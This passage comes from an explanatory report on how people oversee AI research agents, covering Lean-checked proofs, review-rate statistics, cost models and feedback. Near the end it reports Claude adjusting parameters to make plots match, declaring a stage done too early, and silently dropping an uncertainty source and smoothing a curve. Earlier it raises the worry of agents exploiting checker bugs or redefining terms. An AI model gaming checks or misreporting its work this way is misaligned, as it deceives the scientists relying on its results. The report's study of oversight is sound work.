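| Balls | Claude | 8 | 2 | 363 | 23 |
| Balls | GPT | 6 | 2 | 289 | 24 |
| Fish | Claude | 43 | 6 | 428 | 97 |
| Fish | GPT | 2 | 2 | 207 | 39 |
| Salt | Claude | 27 | 5 | 329 | 41 |
| Salt | GPT | 14 | 5 | 273 | 27 |
| Coffee | Claude | 16 | 1 | 115 | 25 |
| Coffee | GPT | 14 | 4 | 273 | 16 |

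A person had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines, or 13%. The real reduction in reading was probably smaller, because these counts cover only the final proofs. Claude's answer about the fish went through six human reviews. If each version had 97 lines to read, the reviewer read about 580 lines in total, more than the 428 in the whole proof.

The answers to the fish question also depended heavily on assumptions. Claude's average estimate was about 5,875 fish and GPT's was about 3,388, but both answers passed. Each agent had requested its own simulated surveys and made its own assumptions about how many fish a survey detects. When Claude varied its detection assumption, its estimate ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000. GPT's figure came from an ordinary numerical calculation that the Lean proof did not cover. A reviewer therefore has to check which numbers in an answer the proof supports.

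This arrangement does address one weakness of human reviewers, who often fail to notice what a report leaves out. A Lean proof can use only premises that are written down, so the agent has to state every assumption its conclusion needs. If the agent from the lake project had worked this way, its definition of the bloom as the yearly peak would have been among the lines shown to the ecologist, who would still have had to realise that it was wrong.

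The evidence for the system is limited. The four questions were simple, and none required the agent to clean and analyse a large, messy dataset. The study included no deliberately bad assumptions, so it cannot show how often a reviewer would approve one. Reviewers also have to read Lean, which most ecologists and chemists would need to learn first.

A more basic limit is that Lean checks only what follows from given premises, while scientists usually argue from observations to a theory. No number of measurements can prove that warm springs cause earlier blooms. Lean could check a statistical argument for this claim only after a person accepts a model of how the measurements came about, and much of the scientific disagreement would be about that model.

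### What people still confirm when a computer checks every step

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because its premises are fixed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points with a real part of exactly ½.

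The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* notes that no human has checked it line by line. Even so, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct the next day. By comparison, twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were only 99% certain it was right.

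Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the answers for the Riemann proof.

**Is the formal statement the right one?** Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib. More than a year before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on the project that produced that definition.

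Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

**Does it prove exactly that statement?** A program called Comparator confirmed that it does. Adamczewski and Bloom, who used the same program, explain that it takes a trusted copy of the statement and requires the submitted theorem to match it exactly, along with every definition the statement depends on. This prevents an agent from, for example, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Comparator also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three and reruns the whole proof through the kernel.

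**Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, all accepted the proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files.

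Only checking the statement requires mathematical judgment, and there is very little to read. The Riemann hypothesis is one line in Mathlib, plus the definitions behind it. But a small mistake there could make the other 17 million lines useless. The statement would be false if it didn't exclude the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, and weaker than the real hypothesis if it excluded too many zeros. Other people wrote the statement long before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

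According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also tested the statement by checking whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in those derivations. Scientists in other fields can similarly derive a familiar consequence from an agent's assumptions and check that it looks right.

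None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that AI proofs like this one meet neither requirement. Their objection does not make the result any less certain, but it matters for what researchers can do next, because without understanding a proof they can cite the theorem but can't easily reuse the proof's ideas.

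People may come to understand a result only after it is released. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a proof of the full hypothesis.

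People also decide what is new. In August 2026, Claude produced a smaller result related to the zeta function. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied how it related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee wrote a version that Lean could check. This let the two checks run at the same time. As the Erdős study found, the comparison with earlier work can easily be the slower of the two.

### People validate a tool once and then rely on it

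The Riemann proof could be certified in a day because people had already tested the checkers. Lotz and Wenzel compare relying on such checkers to using an analyser in a medical laboratory. Staff validate the machine against reference standards and then don't recheck it with every use. The human effort goes into testing the tool, so it does not grow with the number of results.

There seems to be no good measurement of the savings in research, but there is one from software. Theorem Labs had AI models translate 1,276 formal statements from a textbook and prove that each translation was faithful. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that a tool generated the definition of a correct translation for every statement, so no person had to judge each one. The models completed 97% without help. Staff solved six very difficult statements by hand in about two working days, and the models then finished the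 rest. A tool could generate the definitions because the task was the same for every statement. However, an error in how the tool defined a correct translation could have affected all of them.

Even a well-tested tool can have undiscovered faults. Lean's kernel had shown very few serious bugs over many years, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other Lean checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

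Breitner responded by writing a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is much stronger than testing against reference standards, because the proof covers every possible input rather than only the cases someone tried. Such a proof is feasible because a proof checker always does the same precisely defined job. Nobody can write an equivalent proof for a tool that has to "find the spring bloom", because that task has no complete definition to prove the tool against.

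Such a tool has to be tested on examples that resemble its later work. Suppose the ecologist builds a program that finds bloom dates. It is right in 98% of the years with a single bloom but only 40% of the years with a second bloom in August. If 5% of the test years have a second bloom, the program scores 95% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40), which looks good enough to rely on. In a region where a third of the years have a second bloom, the same program would be right only 79% of the time, and it would give no warning of the drop.

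Research agents make this problem worse because they receive a different task each time. Lotz and Wenzel regard the validation of such systems as an open question. An agent's accuracy on benchmark tasks is weak evidence of whether it is right on a new question that resembles none of them. The agent may also change when its developer updates the underlying model, and the old results may then no longer apply.

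A partial solution is to validate each tool an agent uses, such as an image analysis program or a database query, since each has a fixed task. But this doesn't test the agent's decisions about which tools to combine and what data to give them. In the lake project, the agent could give August measurements to a reliable program for calculating trends and get a precise result that doesn't answer the research question. Lotz and Wenzel see no automatic test for these decisions once an agent combines several sources, so a person still has to review them. The review is easier if the agent records which tool or source each intermediate result came from.

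Another solution is to restrict what the agent can do. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system that invents and tests measures of tumour tissue. It can build its ideas only from a few types of cell and tissue, which an earlier program identifies using annotations by pathologists. It also runs each new piece of code on ten small test images before using it. These restrictions make the task much more uniform, but they rule out any discovery that depends on something the pathologists did not label.

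### What a person still has to know

The three arrangements require different knowledge, and people use it at different times:

| Arrangement | What a person examines | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Machines filter, experts judge | Every answer that passes the filter | The subject and its literature, well enough to judge a complete argument |
| People approve premises | The assumptions and the conclusion | Whether the assumptions fit the real situation, and how to read them in formal language |
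| People validate a tool | The tool's performance on test cases | Which cases the tests covered, and whether the new task is similar enough |

In all three cases, the ecologist needs to know that some lakes have a second bloom in August to catch the mistake in the lake project. With a filter, the ecologist has to remember this while reading a finished, persuasive report. When approving premises, the ecologist sees the definition of the bloom by itself, before any results depend on it, which probably makes the mistake easier to notice. With a validated tool, the ecologist has to think of August blooms when choosing the test lakes, possibly years before anyone uses the tool on a lake that has them.

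Teams can also combine the arrangements, as Adamczewski and Bloom did. Bloom approved the formal statements once, and different models then used them in hundreds of attempts. An already validated checker filtered those attempts, leaving solutions to just five of the 68 conjectures for people to study. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the five in six separate attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three different arguments, but they expect mathematicians to need some time to be sure.

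## How much human review is needed and what it costs

A laboratory has to decide how many results a person will review. Its rule for choosing them is its oversight policy, and the share of results sent to a person is the review rate. A higher review rate takes more expert time. How much that time improves reliability depends on whether the policy selects the incorrect results for review and how often reviewers correct them.

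### Sending the doubtful results to a person

In threshold routing, every result carries a score, usually the agent's stated confidence. The laboratory accepts results that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Let *c* be the share it accepts, *q* the accuracy of the accepted results, and *h* the reviewer success rate. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* · *q* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

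Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 725 are correct. The 300 with the lowest scores go to review, and 150 of those are correct. That leaves 700 accepted results, of which 575 (82.1%) are correct. If reviewers get 90% of their 300 right, then

*R* = 0.7 × 0.821 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 84.5%

| Policy | Reviews | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 72.5% |
| Review 300 picked at random | 300 | 77.8% |
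| Review the 300 with the lowest scores | 300 | 84.5% |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 90% |

Without a useful score, the laboratory would need about 686 random reviews to reach 84.5%.

Later reviews add fewer correct results than early ones. Half of the first 300 results are wrong, so reviewing them produces 120 additional correct results. Of the other 700, 82.1% are already correct, and raising the overall share of correct results from 84.5% to 88% would take about 445 more reviews if the laboratory picked them at random. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a scientist needs two hours to redo one data analysis. If a review takes that long and an hour costs $100, the first 300 reviews cost roughly $60,000, or $500 for each additional correct result. The next 445 cost roughly $89,000, or about $2,500 for each additional correct result.

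These figures depend heavily on the 90% success rate. To reach it, reviewers have to find and fix 120 of the 150 wrong results, or 80%, even if they never spoil a correct one. The professionals whom Ma and colleagues tested caught only 34% of planted defects. Reviewers who caught and fixed 34% of the wrong results here would end up with 201 of their 300 results right, a success rate of 67%. Reliability would then be 77.6%, about the same as random routing with reviewers who succeed 90% of the time. Spotting a planted defect is a different task from correcting a wrong result, so the 34% suggests only that 90% may be optimistic.

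### Review rates in a clinical study

No one seems to have measured threshold routing for research agents, but one study has measured it in medicine. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), led by the company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence as a percentage.

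The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified at a target only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached that target. When choosing thresholds, they aimed for reliability five percentage points above the target, because a threshold that barely meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on the next. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

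Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Review rate needed to qualify | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability at that review rate | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. When one correct and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. A laboratory that chooses an agent by its benchmark score could therefore spend much more on review than it expected.

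Chatrath and colleagues assumed a reviewer success rate of 90%. No clinician reviewed the cases the policies sent to people, so the study measured how well the agents' confidence sorted the cases but not how well people would have handled them. The assumption also meant that no policy could exceed 90% accuracy, because the accepted verdicts were always less than 90% accurate. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

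The sorted cases would also be hard. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the test half as on the first half, only about 46% of the verdicts it sent to review were correct. Clinicians would then have to correct roughly four in five of the wrong verdicts to reach 90% accuracy on these cases.

To see how much the assumption mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with other success rates:

| Assumed reviewer success rate | Review rate, GPT-5.4 | Review rate, Sonnet 5 | Average over all systems and targets |
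|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

When reviewers succeed 80% of the time, the average review rate is almost twice as high as with perfect reviewers. Using less reliable reviewers therefore costs more, because the laboratory has to send them more work to reach the same target.

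The review rate at a single target is a noisy way to compare systems. Many agents report only a few distinct confidence levels, so a small change in the target can greatly change the review rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to which results were correct, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen needed more because the nearest threshold that met the target gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above what was required.

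Threshold routing can work even when agents' stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as wrong results tend to score lower than correct ones. In the study, stated confidence was often very inaccurate. When agents answered "medically ambiguous", they were 80% confident on average but right only 34% of the time.

The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. About 22% of the runs contained a serious fault in procedure, and some of those still reached the right verdict. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, the average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and the difference between the two systems shrank from 9.6 percentage points to 5.3. The stricter definition is closer to what a scientist needs, because a faulty method that gives a correct number once may give a wrong one the next time.

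A research laboratory would face two further problems. To choose the threshold, it needs past results with known answers, which are hard to collect when each project is on a new question. It also needs a score that falls when something is wrong. The agent in the lake project would probably be confident in its result, because the code ran properly and repeated runs agreed, so sending only low-confidence results to reviewers would miss the wrong definition of the bloom.

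### Paying for review at every step

People can also review an agent's decisions while it works. The cost then depends on how many decisions the agent makes and which ones need a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for this. If an unattended decision costs *m*, a decision by a person costs *k*, and a project takes *T* decisions on average, the expected cost of a project is

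*C* = *m* · *T* + (*k* − *m*) · Σ *D*(*s*) · *G*(*s*)

Here *s* is a situation the agent may meet, such as "about to choose which lakes to exclude". *D*(*s*) is the average number of times *s* occurs in a project. *G*(*s*) is 1 if the policy calls a person in that situation and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the average number of decisions people make per project.

A second version adds a penalty *λ* for each wrong decision that nobody reviewed:

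*C*(*λ*) = *C* + *λ* × (expected number of wrong unattended decisions)

Suppose the lake project takes 40 decisions. Each decision costs $0.10 if the agent makes it alone and $20 if the ecologist makes it, and a mistake costs $500 to repair later. If the ecologist makes six of the decisions and the agent gets one of the others wrong on average, the project costs 34 × $0.10 + 6 × $20 + $500, or about $623. If the ecologist makes 12 and the average number of mistakes falls to 0.4, the total is about $443. Having the ecologist make all 40 would cost $800, even with no mistakes. The cheapest policy is somewhere in between and depends mostly on the cost of a mistake, which is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance.

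Pal and Bhattacharya tested the approach on a multinational company's records of about 250,000 purchases. Their simulated agent always took the step that employees had taken most often in the same situation. The policy called for a person when the records contained fewer than 50 examples of the situation, when large sums were at stake, or when the next step was too uncertain. They measured uncertainty as entropy in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next step. Two equally likely steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

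Allowing the agent to act under more uncertainty reduced the human work, but more purchases went wrong:

| Uncertainty allowed | Human decisions per purchase | Accuracy of the agent's own steps | Purchases with no wrong step by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% |

As with threshold routing, each gain in reliability takes more human decisions than the last. Going from the loosest of these policies to the middle one took about eight extra human decisions for each additional purchase without a wrong step, and going from the middle one to the strictest took about 13.

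The test counted every human decision as correct, which is even more generous than the 90% in the clinical study. It counted any agent step that differed from the historical record as wrong, even if the step would have worked. The figures therefore show the shape of the trade-off but are a poor guide to how a modern research agent would perform. The rule about past examples would also be hard to apply in research. A company repeats the same purchases thousands of times, whereas an agent working on a new question may rarely meet a situation with 50 precedents, so the rule would require a person at almost every step.

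Long projects need more review because errors accumulate. In the purchasing records, with a limit of 1.5 bits, the agent made 53.3% of decisions unattended but handled only 7.1% of purchases from start to finish without a person. If a research agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 40 steps without an error only 45% of the time.

Expert review is probably most useful in the early steps of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. If a person reviewed only the final result, the agents would therefore often have done a lot of work based on an early mistake. A language model labelled the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

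### How much review organisations use

Many organisations limit the number of steps an agent can take alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in use or in pilot trials, mostly in business. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The survey ended in October 2025, and the limits may have loosened since as agents have improved.

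In the same survey, 74% of respondents said people check their system's output, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 developers answered this question, so the true share with human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks. The survey shows that human review was common, but not that these organisations had found the right amount.

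Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. Some had the judge score its confidence in each answer, then had experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Threshold routing normally sends reviewers only the low-scoring results, so the random sample is needed to measure the accuracy of the results that the laboratory accepts. In the earlier example, checking a random 100 of the 700 accepted results would estimate their accuracy to within about seven percentage points. If the agent or its tasks changed and the accepted results became less accurate, the laboratory would find out only through a sample like this.

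Some organisations have people review all outputs of certain kinds. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an association of life-science companies, says drug companies are adopting a rule that a person must look at everything a language model writes before it goes to a regulator. The rule makes sense where a mistake is very expensive and the number of documents is manageable. It is much harder to apply to the thousands of intermediate claims an agent makes.

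### Estimating accuracy from a small expert sample

Sometimes a laboratory needs to know how accurate an agent's claims are overall, for example to decide whether to use the agent. Because experts' time is expensive, they can check a random sample while a model judge cheaply checks every claim. The judge's average may be wrong, so prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, uses the expert sample to correct it.

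Suppose an agent has made 10,000 claims and the judge passes 90% of them. Experts check a random 200, of which the judge passed 180. They find that 24 of those passes were wrong and that four of the judge's 20 failures were also wrong, meaning that the claims were correct. The judge therefore passed 20 more claims than it should have, or 10% of the sample. Subtracting this from its average gives the corrected estimate:

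90% + (4 − 24)/200 = 80%

To find the uncertainty, let *f* be the judge's verdict on a claim and *Y* the expert's, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If the judge assesses *N* claims and the experts check *n* of them, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√(Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*)

The judge and the experts disagreed on 28 of the 200 claims, so the variance of the difference between their verdicts is 28/200 − 0.1² = 0.13. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is then √(0.13/200 + 0.09/10,000), or about 2.6 percentage points.

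The experts' checks alone also give an estimate of 80%, since they found 160 of the 200 claims correct. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts lowers it to 2.6 points, which the experts could have matched by checking only about 43 more claims.

The judge helps so little because its disagreements with the experts are almost as unpredictable as the experts' verdicts. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, which reduces the standard error here to about 2.5 points. When there are far more judged claims than expert checks, this version can save a share of the expert checks equal to about *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The judge in the example agrees with experts on 86% of claims, but the correlation is only 0.5, so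 it saves a quarter of the expert checks. Saving half would require a correlation of 0.71, and saving 90% would require 0.95.

The same formula can be applied to automated checks of real research agents. The comparison of methods for tracing numbers by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and the test of code auditors by Shen and colleagues, include enough detail to calculate the correlations:

| Automated check | Agreement with the reference labels | Correlation | Expert checks saved |
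|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, tracing numbers | 89% | 0.71 | 51% |
| ReAgent, comparing code with the report | 78% | 0.54 | 29% |
| Strict word-matching checker, tracing numbers | 62% | 0.33 | 11% |
| Auditor that only read the code | 31% | 0.09 | 1% |

These figures are rough because each comes from about 100 cases, and the number-tracing sample was not fully random. Even the best of the four would reduce the number of expert checks needed by only about half. The strict checker is useful for certifying single numbers, but it rejects so many traceable ones that it helps little in estimating the overall share of traceable numbers.

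In the simple version of the method, a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge passes 160 of the 200 claims and fails 40, with 20 errors in each group. The errors cancel out, so its average is exactly right, and it agrees with the experts 80% of the time. But the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 2.8 from the experts alone. A laboratory should therefore measure how strongly a judge's verdicts correlate with those of experts before relying on it to save them time.

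The method has other limits that would remain even with a better judge. It estimates how many claims are wrong but does not identify them, so in the first example about 2,000 wrong claims would still be mixed in with the rest. The experts' sample has to be random, so it cannot consist only of claims that a routing policy sent them. Claims from the same report often share an error, so the sample should cover many reports.

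It also assumes the experts are always right. If they accept one in five wrong claims and never reject a correct one, an estimate of 80% means only 75% of the claims are correct. Checking more claims would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

### What expert time costs

The study of published social science by Brodeur and colleagues gives a rough measure of the expert time needed to find errors. Teams averaged 2.8 researchers and worked for seven hours, so a typical team spent about 20 person-hours on a paper. If teams in each group were of average size, those without AI spent nearly 12 person-hours per major error found, and those that could use ChatGPT spent about 26. Finding errors in an agent's work could take more or less time.

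Running an agent is often cheap compared with human review. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used the most capable models available, because running them cost a negligible amount next to paying experts such as doctors and senior engineers. Creating a set of test cases with known answers can also take a lot of expert work. Two teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling theirs.

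Supervising a long run takes less time per day but continues for longer. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let an agent design an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. The agent submitted around 150 computing jobs, which used 2,400 hours of GPU time. The record lists only nine human interventions, including the initial instructions and the decision to stop. The other seven average about one every ten days.

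Counting interventions understates the work of supervision. In one intervention, the researchers told the agent to try larger changes to the design because its results had stopped improving, which they could notice only by following its progress. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the computing would have cost $4,800, as much as 48 hours of expert time at $100 an hour. An hour of supervision each working day would therefore have cost about as much as the computing.

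Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) reports that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that respondents save about seven hours a week. A tenth of that is 42 minutes, and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

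These are the researchers' own estimates, and they cover all uses of AI, from chatbots to agents. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users. It also measured only how long people spend checking, not whether they check well enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects.

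### When testing takes a laboratory

Checking many claims requires an experiment, not just reading and reanalysis. Health and life scientists in the survey reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, which in those fields can mean laboratory tests. These tests can cost far more than an expert's time. Google DeepMind (2024) estimates that a single X-ray crystallography experiment, which determines the structure of a protein, can take years and cost about $100,000.

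When tests are this expensive, the share of tested ideas that are correct matters a great deal. If each test costs $100,000 and one idea in ten is correct, a laboratory would spend an average of $1 million for each correct idea it confirms. A cheap preliminary check that passes 90% of correct ideas and rejects 90% of wrong ones would raise the share to half and reduce the cost to $200,000. However, the laboratory would never test the 10% of correct ideas that the check rejected.

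Agents have made the shortage of laboratory time more noticeable. In the survey by Google and MIT, 41% of researchers said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, told Gamble that it did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. A longer backlog could therefore mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or that AI has given them more ideas not worth testing.

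Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a finding. Codreanu suggests that AI could help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. These goals can conflict, because the easiest hypothesis to test may also be the least interesting. About half of the researchers surveyed said that AI already encourages them to choose safer projects, and a scoring system that favours cheap tests could strengthen that tendency.

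Choosing well is valuable, as an example in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) shows. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped, but neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better than an expert, and the tests were feasible only because the list was so short.

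The other response is to build more laboratories. Google DeepMind, which develops research agents and is investing in automated laboratories, argues that governments should fund both automated and existing facilities. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. But robots are expensive and suit only some fields. They also cannot make cells grow faster, so for some experiments automation would allow more tests at once without shortening the wait for each result.

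Scientific publishing has a similar queue. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Its moderators were also seeing more thin papers with a narrow scope. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement, describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 that month. The cap limits how much work each person can create for moderators, but not how many people submit. It also applies regardless of quality, so it delays researchers who have several sound papers ready.

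## How human feedback changes an agent's work

A reviewer who finds a mistake can discard the result or tell the agent what to change. Feedback can fix the result and sometimes later ones too. How much it helps depends on when the agent receives it, what it contains and whether the agent still has it in the next run.

### What the agent can do with a comment

A comment before the run is the easiest to act on, because no work depends on the mistake yet. If someone catches the mistake at a checkpoint during the run, the agent has to redo only the work that followed from it. If the comment comes after the result, the agent may have to repeat the whole analysis. Emami and colleagues note that early AI-scientist systems needed people only to set the question and evaluate the final output.

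When a correction comes that late, people often change the text instead of the research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a round of editing with the agent to tone down overoptimistic claims. Such editing makes the claims match the evidence from the experiments, but it adds no new evidence.

Comments also differ in content. The ecologist from the lake project could respond to the August blooms in four ways:

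| Feedback | Example | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | "This isn't good enough." | Try again without knowing what to change |
| A named error | "The bloom date for this lake is in August." | Correct that lake, and perhaps look for others like it |
| A corrected assumption | "The bloom is the spring peak, not the yearly one." | Redo every step that used the old definition |
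| A new test | "Check that every bloom date falls before June." | Run the test on each new version, including versions nobody reads |

If one of the project's 40 decisions is wrong, the agent can't tell which one from a rejection alone, and it may change a sound one. Naming the error narrows the search, but the agent could respond by dropping the lake instead of fixing the error.

The closest measurement of how much detailed feedback helps comes from web software. In a small study in *WatchPoint* (2026), two graduate students commented on web pages that a coding agent had built. The agent fixed 62% of the failing tasks after comments from the student who described specific faults, such as a bar that was not stacked at the bottom. It fixed 44% after comments from the other student, who wrote remarks like "I think it's fine". Because only one student gave each kind of feedback, the gap may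 have other causes.

### Correcting the question before the run

Infobae retells a case that Elie Dolgin reported in the 24 September 2026 issue of *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is poorly controlled in most cancers and that researchers have struggled for decades to block.

Before Co-Scientist read any papers, Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt spent almost an hour correcting its interpretation of the question. It had identified certain protein clusters as the drug, when they were the target. It had also treated the clusters as always activating genes, although some repress them.

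Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The remaining strategy was to stick the clusters together until the cell can no longer read the DNA. Researchers at the laboratory had been thinking about dissolving the clusters, and Overholt said nobody there had considered anything like the system's strategy.

Nobody seems to have run the uncorrected question for comparison, so the effect of that hour is unmeasured. But a system that mistakes the target for the drug is working on a different problem. The two biologists could correct the mistake only because they knew the biology, and if they hadn't corrected it, they would have had to discover it from the system's finished strategies.

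The original request had left out the deadlines and budget of a doctorate. When Pertl added them and ran the request again weeks later, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. The original idea had depended on an unstated assumption about resources.

### A physics calculation under supervision

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole project, a calculation in particle physics. His account appeared in March 2026 as Anthropic's *vibe physics*. It covers one expert's experience with one project, was published by the model's developer, and predates much stronger models.

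The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there. He chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and could therefore check every step. He first gave the leading models the whole task in a single prompt, and all of them failed.

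For the supervised attempt, he allowed himself only text prompts, so he didn't edit files or paste in his own calculations. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, so it could look up earlier work instead of holding everything in its context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

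Claude needed supervision even in the simple stages. It said it was ready for the second stage after finishing seven of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

When Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. Over the next couple of days, Claude fixed the mistakes he pointed out, and he kept asking it to double-check until no more errors turned up.

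The work was still wrong, even though its plot looked just as a physicist would have hoped. Schwartz had asked for a band showing three sources of theoretical uncertainty. Claude decided that one source was too large and dropped it, then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.

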